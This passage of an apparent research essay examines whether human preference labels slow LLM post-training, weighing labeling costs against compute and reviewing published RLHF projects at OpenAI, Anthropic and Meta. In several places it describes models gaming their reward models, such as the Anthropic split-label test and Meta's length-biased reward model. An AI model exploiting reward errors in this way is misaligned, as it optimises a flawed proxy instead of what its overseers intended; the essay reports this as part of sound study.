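In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of large data labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labeling total was about 3.1 times the compute total. If these trends continue, they write, high-quality human data "will be the bottleneck for AI progress".

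Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The 88-fold figure can't be growth in the whole industry's revenue. Zhu and Kang attribute most of it to Mercor, which reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so an extra $99 million could not have multiplied the industry's revenue by 88. The figure looks more like an average of individual companies' growth rates, which one very small company can dominate. Zhu and Kang don't expect such growth to last.

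Most of the disagreement with Greenblatt over the 3.1 arises because Zhu and Kang count only the compute for final training runs, leaving out the research that came before them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide margins of error.

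If final runs took similar shares at the companies in Zhu and Kang's sample, human data cost about 30% to 70% as much as all research compute, not 310%. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Greenblatt's ratio implies. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because a vendor's revenue includes sales to all its customers, while Zhu and Kang count compute only for selected models. They name none of Google's models, for example, so anything Google paid these vendors would raise the estimated cost of labels but not of compute. However, vendor revenue also leaves out labeling by a laboratory's own staff, which makes the estimated cost of labels too low.

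In one of Zhu and Kang's own examples, labeling is a larger or smaller expense than compute depending on which compute is counted. MiniMax trained its M1 model with RL on about 140,000 samples, using some $500,000 of compute. Zhu and Kang suppose that human labeling would cost $100 per sample, or $14 million in total, which is 28 times the cost of that compute. But MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, ten times the supposed cost of labeling. The $14 million is hypothetical, because MiniMax didn't disclose what it spent on labeling.

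Their other example has the same weakness. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in compute to train, and they estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000. They point out that even if their data costs were ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 times as much as compute for M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. This allows for errors in the price per item, but the comparison still leaves out the experiments.

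### Why the bills say little about the wait

Both sides compare amounts of money, but a cheap preference label can still take weeks to arrive. Under Greenblatt's spending limit, a company could sign 200 contracts a year like Lambert's six-week, $500,000 example. Even at $100 per label, it could buy a million labels, more than seven times the number of human helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic used for its 2022 constitutional AI models. The limit would hardly restrict preference labeling on that scale. Even if Greenblatt is right about spending, a team could still lose six weeks in every cycle waiting for labels.

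Expensive data, on the other hand, may cause no delay. Erdil and colleagues assume that laboratories use each RL task several times across research and final training runs. A laboratory can buy a large stock of tasks once and use it again in later cycles. If a team needs fresh preference labels on a new model's answers, it can't stockpile them in the same way, even if they are cheap. We can't tell from the labeling companies' revenues how much came from each kind of purchase. Epoch AI lists Mercor and Surge among the established data vendors that now also build RL environments.

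A team that finds labels too expensive may not order any, so it never has to wait for them. Human preference data was too expensive for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*. Its team of 10 to 15 people used synthetic data and still matched the performance of Meta's Llama models. Yet Lambert, who worked on that project, writes that leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. The data could give them an advantage whether or not they ever had to wait for it.

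Greenblatt's 25% can be converted into time only loosely. If the limit made progress 25% slower, a year's progress would take 12/0.75 = 16 months, and the extra four months would be a quarter of that time. In Amdahl's law, p would be 0.25, and lifting the limit would speed up progress by a factor of 1.33. A quarter of a 42-day cycle is ten and a half days. If "25% slower" instead means that everything takes 25% longer, the share is only a fifth. Greenblatt says less than 25%, so these figures are upper bounds.

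However, they are not upper bounds on the time teams spend waiting for labels. Greenblatt compares a smaller data budget with the actual one, but measuring the wait would require comparing actual labels with instant ones. If a team would wait three weeks for labels under either budget, his estimate doesn't include those weeks. And some of the slowdown he allows for might not be waiting, because a lab with less data could run just as many cycles and improve its model less in each.

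### A limit with another close behind it

Even if labels held cycles up, faster labels might have gained little. By Amdahl's law, instant labels would speed up a cycle by less than 10% only if the wait for labels took less than about 9% of it, or under four days out of 42. The argument fails for the invented cycle, where the wait is 14 days. For the gain to be that small, more of the wait would have to overlap with other work, or other stages would have to take longer. A 28-day reinforcement learning run like Olmo 3.1's, for example, would lengthen the cycle to 63 days, and instant labels would then make it about 1.29 times as fast (63/49) instead of 1.5 times.

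When a laboratory runs many cycles at once, the scarcest resource sets the pace:

$$\text{cycles per year} = \min(\text{cycles the labels allow},\ \text{cycles the compute allows},\ \ldots)$$

Suppose a laboratory can buy enough labels for 26 cycles a year and enough compute for 30. Unlimited labels would raise its pace by only 15%, to 30 cycles, because compute would then be the limit. If it had enough compute for 52 cycles, unlimited labels would double its pace. An engineer waiting for labels would see much the same delay in either case.

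No well-known advocate makes this argument about preference labels. The closest is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper covers data of every kind and is mostly about a future in which AI does AI research. It predicts that data shortages will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. It gives the example of 2025, when a shortage of high-quality internet text held progress back but new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. It also points out that researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment, so running more experiments takes more compute but not necessarily more data. For preference labels, that is true only while the objective stays the same and the old labels still suit the new model.

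Greenblatt's account of model sizes offers some indirect support for this view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies train smaller models than they otherwise might, accepting weaker final performance so they can complete more training runs and learn faster. That choice makes sense if training time or compute limits the pace, but it would do little to shorten the wait if teams were mostly waiting for labelers. However, Greenblatt also gave other reasons for the choice, including large training runs that had gone badly, and part of the time saved is in pretraining, which doesn't use preference labels.

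## How long labels took in published projects, and what ran meanwhile

To work out how long researchers waited for labels, we need dates, volumes and some idea of what else the team was doing. A company's spending on labels can't show this. The most useful published accounts cover six projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 2019 and 2024. In those years, fresh human labels were the normal input to post-training, and researchers began to call them a bottleneck. The newest account is more than two years old, and none describes how a laboratory works in late 2026.

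### The run that paused for labels

The earliest and clearest case of training waiting for labels is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a labeler working through Scale AI picked the best of four outputs. The style models needed about 5,000 of these judgments, while the largest summarization runs used 60,000.

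In some runs, which the researchers called online, labeling and reinforcement learning went on at the same time. The program sent the current model's outputs to labelers, retrained the reward model on their answers at intervals, and kept training. If the language model got too far ahead of the labelers, the reward model would be scoring outputs unlike any that a person had judged. The researchers therefore set a schedule for how many labels the program needed before each step:

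$$L(x) = L_{\text{end}} - (L_{\text{end}} - L_{\text{start}})(1 - x)^2$$

Here x is the fraction of the run's 2 million training episodes (each one prompt and one output) completed so far. L_start is the number of labels needed before training starts, and L_end is the number needed by the end. Whenever the program had fewer than L(x) labels, it paused until more arrived.

The squared term puts most of the labels early in the run. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000. It needs about 21,900 new labels in the first quarter of training and only about 3,100 in the last. By the halfway point, it needs 47,500 in total. If labels arrive at a steady rate, any pauses will come mostly near the start.

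A second rule kept the labelers busy. Whenever the program had sent fewer than L(x) + 1,000 requests in total, it sent another batch, so that about 1,000 were always outstanding. The rule also limited how far labelers could get ahead, because if training was slower than labeling, they would finish the outstanding requests and then have to wait for the model.

Ziegler and colleagues don't report how long their runs paused for labels, but one incident suggests that the waits weren't always long. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and because labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished, so the run probably took hours rather than weeks. They suggested letting labelers stop a bad run, which makes sense only if labelers see its output while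 it trains. A run that collected labels as it went may therefore have fitted into a single night, at least for the easier tasks.

### Why OpenAI moved to batches

Ziegler and colleagues decided not to continue with this system, even though they thought online labels had given the best results on summarization. Slow labeling was not among their reasons.

One problem was that labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran as one distributed software system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. Debugging was also hard because the researchers couldn't easily work on one part at a time. They often had to switch to a separate reward model run to find a fault, then switch back.

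The researchers stressed quality control most among their problems. Scale had to rework its usual checks to return answers quickly. By the time those checks identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended, sometimes well after.

The researchers thought the online setup had damaged their results. Their summarization models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones. Checking whether a summary copies the text is quick, so a labeler who did little else could work fast. The researchers blamed the online setup for their failure to catch this.

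Their alternative was to collect a batch of labels, train a reward model on it, run reinforcement learning with that reward model frozen, and then collect another batch of labels on the new model's outputs. Each batch could then take far longer, leaving time to check it. They had demanded fast turnaround even for experiments that didn't need it, and planned to relax that demand.

So a team that had built a system for getting labels quickly chose to get them more slowly, which is good evidence that latency was not its worst problem. Working in batches still introduces a wait between runs, but that wait is less disruptive than a pause in the middle of a run, because the GPUs can do something else and researchers can work on the reward model without breaking the rest of the system.

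### Thousands of hours of labeling, days of training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the batch plan at OpenAI, again on Reddit posts. They alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on all the labels they had, but they kept changing how they collected data and trained models as labels accumulated, so there are no clean rounds to count. Development and labeling evidently overlapped, though they give no dates to show by how much.

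"Learning to summarize from human feedback" reports that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and that the final reinforcement learning run for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Comparing the two requires converting both to calendar time.

Timings from another OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), allow a rough check on the labeling hours. Researchers estimated that labelers took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to make each comparison. When labelers compared several summaries of the same passage, the average fell to about 1.8 minutes per comparison, including reading. At 1.8 to 4 minutes each, the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries would take about 1,900 to 4,300 hours, which is consistent with "thousands of labeler hours". Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 contractors by name, who would have needed about 1.3 to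 3 weeks if all of them had worked full time.

The final run's 320 GPU-days would take five days on 64 GPUs. The number of GPUs is not public, but with more than about 35, the run would have taken less time than even the low estimate for labeling. This comparison understates training time because it counts only the final run. For each reward model, the team tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds.

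It also leaves out much of the human work around the labels. Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early hires, and wrote instructions. They built their own labeling website and put new labelers through paid training. Later they held office hours, made video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post, which slowed every label but exposed ambiguous summaries. Even with instant labels, the researchers would still have had to work out what they meant by a good summary.

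There are signs, though, that Stiennon and colleagues wanted more labels than they could get. Using the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected one label per comparison so they could label as many comparisons as possible. They also wanted to compare their method with a model trained on an equally large set of high-quality human-written summaries, but didn't collect that set because of the time and cost. The experiment therefore never ran, although the missing data were written summaries rather than preference labels.

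Ouyang and colleagues give no schedule for InstructGPT, but their figures show a similar imbalance. The earlier estimate of three and a half weeks of ranking, at ten minutes per prompt, covered only the training prompts. Labelers also ranked outputs for almost 18,000 validation prompts, which brings the total to more than five weeks.

Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. At equal efficiency, a cluster that could pretrain GPT-3 in 30 days would finish the reinforcement learning in half a day. It would probably take longer, because generating answers uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. When Meta later trained Llama 2, generation was initially slowed by a factor of about 20. With the same slowdown, the InstructGPT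 run would have taken ten days on this cluster, still well under five weeks.

Labeling was probably the longest single job in the project, but most of those five weeks need not have delayed other work. Most of the comparisons were between answers from supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so labelers could start as soon as a supervised model existed. They could continue while researchers trained reward models on the labels already collected.

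### Five weeks of weekly updates at Anthropic

Anthropic's first large RLHF project came closest to a regular cycle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of label collection. The first produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, all on answers from the initial model. In the second, the model typically wrote 16 candidate answers and a preference model picked which ones to show labelers. This stage added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness.

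In the third stage, they updated their preference models and assistants roughly once a week and gave crowdworkers the new assistants. Over about five weeks, this produced 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, or around 4,400 a week.

Bai and colleagues explain that most of their results come from the first two stages of data because they ran those experiments and evaluations while collecting the third. This is the most direct published evidence that labeling and other work overlapped.

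It is weaker evidence about the length of the weekly cycle. Many of the experiments examined how preference models change with size, or how far a model can exploit the one that scores it. The next week's assistant didn't depend on this research, so the researchers could have been fully occupied while the assistant's training still waited for labels.

Anthropic often deployed several versions of its model at once, partly to compare them and partly to get more varied answers. This also meant that crowdworkers always had something to label, even while a new model was in training.

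Anthropic kept labeling simple by letting crowdworkers largely decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It checked the quality of their writing instead of how often their choices matched the researchers'. About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for Stiennon and colleagues' labelers on a subset of their comparisons. A team that accepts noisier labels can skip much of OpenAI's preparation.

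Crowdworkers told Anthropic that conversations in the second stage took longer with the models that generated many candidate answers, and the company raised their pay to compensate. Faster models would have sped up labeling without any change to the workforce.

Bai and colleagues also avoided collecting some human labels for testing. They wrote that asking crowdworkers to compare versions of the assistant from different points in training "can be slow and expensive", so for some tests they split their labels in half and trained a set of preference models on each half. They trained the assistant on scores from one set and used the other to check its progress.

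### Fourteen batches and five versions at Meta

Meta collected comparisons on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023. It gathered 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model during the project. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last as Meta brought in more annotators and they became more efficient, so the first seven weeks produced only a fifth of the total.

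Fourteen weekly batches for five versions averages 2.8 weeks of labeling per version. The team may have had to wait for several batches before it had enough labels for each version. Meta thought it important to collect labels on the latest model's answers before training the next model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on new kinds of answers. Meta's reward models were also still improving with more data when collection ended.

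The other explanation is that labels arrived faster than the team could use them. Training, testing and choosing the next version may have taken almost three weeks, while new batches kept arriving. If so, faster labeling would only have added to the backlog of unused labels.

The growth in batch size could help show whether labeling or training and testing set the pace. If labeling did, and every version needed the same number of new labels, about 284,000, the first version would have been possible just after the seventh week and the others in weeks 10, 12, 13 and 14. The wait for each version would have shrunk from seven weeks to one. If training and testing set the pace, the versions should have come at more even intervals. Meta published the size of each batch but not the dates of the versions, so only someone with those dates could check. Even then, the result would not be conclusive,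 because later versions may have needed more labels to improve at all.

For the last version, Meta added a stage of reinforcement learning with PPO. Each step took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, and Meta trained its models for 200 to 400 steps, so the stage took about 18 to 37 hours. Each weekly batch of labels took several times as long to collect. The earlier versions instead used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers and then trains on the ones the reward model scores highest. Meta didn't say how long that took, or how long it spent on reward models and evaluation.

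Meta trained its first reward models on public datasets while its own labels were still coming in. It relied first on reward model scores to choose between candidate models, partly to iterate faster, and saved human evaluation for major versions. For the next round of labeling, it drew answers from both the new version and the previous one, so annotators compared the two versions while producing training data.

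*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, describes six rounds for Llama 3.1, each with new preference labels and new examples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels so far, so the team could start work on it before a new batch was complete. The final step, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning run. Meta used only the latest batches for that step, so it had to wait for them.

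Meta gives no dates for the rounds, so how long it waited is unknown. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert quotes a member of the Llama 3 post-training team who said the simple procedure let people explore areas such as coding and mathematics "async" and feed their data into the same loop. If that worked as described, late labels in one subject would not necessarily have delayed work on another.

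The number of rounds is a poor guide to what limited Meta. Lambert thinks laboratories train in several rounds mostly for practical reasons. Vendors deliver the data in rounds, and a series of small training runs lets a team check that a project is on track before committing everything to the last one. A team might choose five or six rounds to check its progress even if all its labels arrived on the first day.

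### When the buyer is the slow party

Lambert has bought preference data himself, and his book describes the process from the buyer's side. In his six-week example, the first weekly batches are used for calibration and the buyer hopes to see gains by week four or five, which leaves the buyer little time.

Buyers must book labelers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, but this need not delay the cycle, because they can book before the model to be judged exists. If the model isn't ready by the booked date, though, the buyer often can't move the booking.

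Lambert says that before the first delivery, the buyer needs working training code, evaluation tools and a plan for using the results. Without them, the buyer can't tell the vendor what is wrong with the early batches. If the team takes three weeks to get its first reward model running, half the contract is over, and the team's feedback can improve only the last three deliveries. Data that doesn't fit into an existing pipeline is often out of date before anyone uses it.

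A team buying human preferences for the first time may reach the last weeks of collection with no clear gains and still have to keep collecting labels on answers from models it has little confidence in. Lambert expects that laboratories have spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model. In these cases the labels arrived on time, but the buyer wasn't ready. Faster delivery would have made things worse by leaving the team even less time to catch up.

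Vendors cause some of the delays. They favor large budgets and famous names, so new customers can struggle to get data quickly. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. A small company and a leading laboratory could therefore have had very different waits in the same month. His account is one person's experience of a fast-moving market, but it shows that a team that reports six weeks of labeling may have been rushing to keep up.

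### How large labeling's share could have been

Anthropic and Meta published enough to set upper and lower limits on the share of the cycle spent only waiting for labels. The upper limit applies if no other necessary work was done during labeling, and the lower limit applies if such work continued throughout.

Anthropic's cycle took about seven days, but Bai and colleagues don't say how much of that went to training and deploying the new models. If that work took one day and nothing overlapped, labeling could have accounted for up to six days, or 86% of the cycle. If it took three days, labeling could have accounted for up to four, or 57%. If the other necessary work filled the whole week while labelers continued with the models already deployed, labeling would have added no time to the cycle.

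The higher figures are somewhat doubtful. At four minutes each, the slower of the two rates from the book-summarizing project, 4,400 comparisons would take about 290 hours, or less than 15 hours a week for each of 20 people. Comparisons may well take longer when they involve conversations with an assistant, but crowdworkers could probably have supplied a week's labels in a few days if Anthropic had been waiting for them.

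Meta produced five versions in 14 weeks, so a cycle averaged 19.6 days. The upper limit for labeling's share of that cycle is 96%, which assumes that the only other work on each version was an 18-hour PPO run, the shortest training time the published figures support. The true share must be well below that, because Meta also needed time for reward models, rejection sampling and evaluation. The lower limit is again zero, if labels were piling up while the team worked on other things.

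Meta's rule about fresh labels gives an estimate in between. If one weekly batch of labels on the latest model's answers was enough to begin the next version, the wait for labels took at most 7 of the 19.6 days, or 36%, and instant labels would have made the cycle up to 1.56 times as fast. If each version needed all 2.8 batches, waiting could have taken a much larger share of the cycle.

These limits are too wide to settle the argument, but a laboratory could narrow them by recording four dates for each version: when the model was ready for labelers, when the last label used for the next version arrived, when everything else needed for training was ready, and when training began. The exposed wait is the time from the third date to the second if the labels came last, and zero otherwise. The pause log from OpenAI's 2019 runs would give the same information to the minute. Laboratories may well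 have such records, since they track vendor deliveries and cluster use, but none has published them.

| Project | Rounds and pace | Preference labels | Did training wait? | What else was under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style and summaries (OpenAI, 2019) | Continuous in online runs, with the reward model trained 20 times per run | About 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | Yes, whenever labels fell behind schedule; total pause unknown | Reinforcement learning, between pauses |
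| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | Large batches, no fixed rounds | 64,832 comparisons | Probably between batches; no dates | Changes to labeling and training methods |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | No schedule published | Rankings for about 51,000 prompts, including validation | Unknown; most labels needed only a supervised model | Not reported |
| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 comparisons, after 140,000 in earlier stages | Unknown | Most of the paper's experiments, on older labels |
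| Llama 2-Chat (Meta, 2023) | 14 weekly batches, five versions | 1,418,091 comparisons | For some new labels before each version; length unknown | Reward model training and comparison of versions |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Six rounds, no dates | New labels in every round | For the latest batches before DPO; length unknown | Separate work on coding, mathematics and other areas |

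## Whether labels must come from the current model

Before training each new version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta wanted people to judge answers from the current one. If labels have to be on-policy in this way, a team can't stockpile them, and each round of training has to wait for new labels. How long human labeling delays a cycle therefore depends largely on how quickly the labels go out of date.

### Why labels go out of date

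A reward model learns from the answers that labelers saw, but reinforcement learning can then produce very different ones, as Ziegler and colleagues explained. This shift is more harmful than a random one would be, because training steers the language model toward answers that score highly, including those whose scores are too high by mistake. If labelers slightly preferred the longer of two short answers, for example, the reward model may give a very long answer an even higher score, though no labeler saw one like it.

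Researchers usually measure how far a model has moved with the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the trained model, π_0 the model it started from, and y an answer that π writes to prompt x. The divergence is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as the trained model favors answers that the original model rarely wrote. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow* that in Anthropic's first large RLHF project the average ratio inside the logarithm exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. Small changes can produce a ratio this large, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or parts of words). In a 250-token answer, making each token about 10% more likely is enough.

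In that project, Bai and colleagues ran a test with split labels. The two sets of preference models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the models used for training gave higher scores than the other set, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors in the training models. Both sets had learned from the same kinds of answers, so the test would have missed any errors they shared.

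The harmlessness labels went out of date sooner than the helpfulness labels. At one stage of the project, the assistant's answers scored near the top of the range in the labeled data for harmlessness, but well within the range for helpfulness. Newer labels alone might not have fixed this. Crowdworkers had been told to pick the more harmful of two answers, so their choices gave little guidance about what an excellent answer would look like. The researchers hoped to change those instructions in future work.

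### Labeling once or throughout training

Ziegler and colleagues used human labelers to compare two kinds of training run. In one, labeling continued on the model's new answers as it trained. The other used the same number of labels, all on the original model's answers. With 5,000 labels, the two methods differed little on the two style tasks. Judges split 50 to 50 on cheerful writing and preferred continuous labeling by 52 to 48 on descriptive writing. These tasks were easy to learn from few labels, since models trained on 20,000 did hardly any better.

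On summarization with 60,000 labels, judges preferred the summaries from continuous labeling 65% of the time for news articles. For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71% and its results table gives 64%. Ziegler and colleagues warned that results varied considerably between training runs, that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive, and that a gap they saw in an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise. The human judgments also look noisy, since on Reddit posts a model trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 by 60 to 40, a difference almost as large as the one between the two ways of collecting labels.

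Anthropic's comparison is stronger evidence. Its weekly updated assistant had done better than earlier ones, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants for helpfulness, with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other used about 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 from the stage when a preference model picked the best of several candidate answers, and 15,000 from the weekly updated assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

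This shows that labels on better answers are worth more, but not that those answers must come from the model in training. Anthropic trained a new assistant in each iteration instead of continuing with the old one, so the "online" labels were on answers from earlier assistants. A third of the winning mixture came from the oldest stage. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of weekly updates from the benefit of picking good candidates, which doesn't require a newly trained assistant.

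*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later examined in more detail what to do with old labels. It simulated four rounds of labeling and training on a 410-million-parameter model, with a larger reward model in place of the labelers. In the first round, heavy training lowered the model's true score, eventually to below zero. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even after heavy training, although most methods gained little after the third.

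Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. That isn't surprising, because by round four it had four times as many labels as a reward model trained only on the newest ones. But even when limited to the size of a single round, a mixture of labels from every round did slightly better than all-new labels. If that holds for large models and real people, a team can fill much of each round's quota with labels from earlier rounds.

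### Fresh answers without fresh labels

"On-policy" can refer to the answers a model trains on or to the human judgments behind the reward, and only the judgments require people. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline method trained a language model directly on a fixed set of labeled pairs. Their online method used the same labels to train a preference model, which then judged new answers as the language model generated them.

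The online method did better on all four datasets, including OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It generally produced better answers at the same KL divergence, and its best models were better too. The researchers used a separate preference model as the judge, and none of the language models was state of the art. But neither method used new human labels, so the whole advantage came from training on fresh answers.

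Dong and colleagues used the same idea because they couldn't afford fresh human feedback. They suggest it works because a reward model generalizes to unfamiliar answers better than the language model does, which makes old labels more useful for training a reward model than for training the language model directly.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied a separate question, how often the answers need refreshing, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how many training steps passed before they switched to the latest version of the model to generate answers. An automatic checker graded mathematics answers, and an existing reward model scored replies to ordinary user requests.

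| Latest model takes over writing answers | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never (all answers written in advance) | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | Too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the answers every ten steps worked nearly as well as refreshing them at every step, and both worked far better than never refreshing them. But a single reward model scored all the answers to user requests, and it was never updated with new human labels. It was biased toward long answers, and the model being trained exploited that bias, so its answers grew longer during training. The researchers corrected for length when they chose which version of the trained model to keep, which also required no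 new labels.

Even if these results are evidence for on-policy labels, a team needs computing time every few steps to write and score answers, but it needs people again only when the reward model's errors start to matter.

### Using one model's labels for another

A laboratory could save more time if it could reuse labels collected for one model on another. Lambert reported in Interconnects that his team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried this with preference data and failed. He thought such data may be tied to the model it was meant to improve. The attempt used a small paid contract, and he gave no details of the models or the method, so the failure might have had another cause.

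Other teams had more success with borrowed labels. Meta kept public preference datasets in its training mixture for Llama 2-Chat's reward models and saw no harm from them. Dong and colleagues trained their preference model entirely on public data, including labels on answers from much older OpenAI and Anthropic models. They used it to train a model based on Llama 3 8B that did well on chatbot benchmarks. Neither team tested whether the same number of labels on its own model's answers would have worked better.

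*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, suggests that reuse can fail when the reward model comes from a different lineage than the model being trained. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same language model, an early version of Tülu 3 8B. Reasonably good reward models from the same lineage all raised its average score on nine tests from 54.1 to about 60. But reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often brought no improvement, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. Both lineages start from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in post-training.

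The mismatched reward models failed only when the language model trained on their scores, which is when it can find and exploit errors. When the researchers instead had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the same Tülu model, the reward models' scores on the benchmark predicted the results well (a correlation of 0.87), whatever their lineage.

*RewardBench 2* recommends copying a good reward model's recipe instead of using the finished model. A laboratory with a new language model would therefore retrain its reward model from the new starting point, using labels it already has. In the invented 42-day cycle, that takes three days of computing instead of 14 days of labeling. But results also got worse when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning, and retraining on the same labels wouldn't fix that.

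### Later labels are closer calls

As Llama 2-Chat improved, its answers became harder to compare. Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was in each pair. Over 14 weeks, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share of strong preferences fell. Meta attributed this to annotators having to choose between two equally good answers. It had also asked them to write harder prompts over time, which may have contributed.

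A reward model learns less about which answer is better from close calls. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices correctly when annotators called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% for near-ties, barely above chance. Anthropic saw a similar but smaller drop. Its final preference model correctly predicted about 74% of comparisons from the first stage of data collection, 70% from the second and 67% from the last.

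If people pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, a majority vote of seven people will be right more than 95% of the time. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the vote needs about 270 people to be right 95% of the time. A reward model doesn't need a reliable majority on every pair, because it learns patterns across many prompts, but it still needs more labels to learn a faint preference than a strong one.

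So the labels a team needs most of are often those on its best model's answers, which it can't collect in advance. Meta's reward models were still improving at the end, so the later labels had some value. But Meta's weekly batches had grown 45-fold by then. A team in that position needs many labels per week as well as a quick start.

### Needing fewer labels by choosing them well

A team can avoid many near-ties by choosing which answers to show people. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Google DeepMind that does this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small networks attached then makes 100 estimates of how likely each answer is to beat each of the others. The system selects for labeling the pair on which the estimates differ most. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment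 was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the system almost no information, so it chose a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues' system updates both models after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a model trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. They put the gains from earlier methods at two to five times. They also predict that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but that extrapolates far beyond their data. Their labeler was another reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they haven't shown the same gain with people. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also reports needing fewer labels, by using past labels to work out which new ones would be most informative.

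Needing a tenth as many labels may not make labeling ten times faster, because the models have to be updated after each batch. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take about 312 updates, one after another. Meta collected almost 250,000 comparisons in its last week of collection. At that pace, 200,000 ordinary labels would take less than six days, and the DeepMind system would finish sooner only if it could collect each batch and update its models in under 26 minutes. At the 4,400 comparisons a week that Anthropic collected in 2022, 200,000 labels would take 45 weeks, while the DeepMind system would finish in less than four weeks even at two hours per update.

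Choosing labels well helps most when throughput is low and labelers can answer almost immediately. With a vendor that delivers once a week, 312 updates would take six years. A buyer using that vendor would have to choose thousands of pairs at a time, and would probably lose some of the benefit. However, Asghari and colleagues found that renewing the answers every 25,600 labels worked better than collecting everything at the start, and that could be done on a weekly schedule.

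### How fresh is fresh enough

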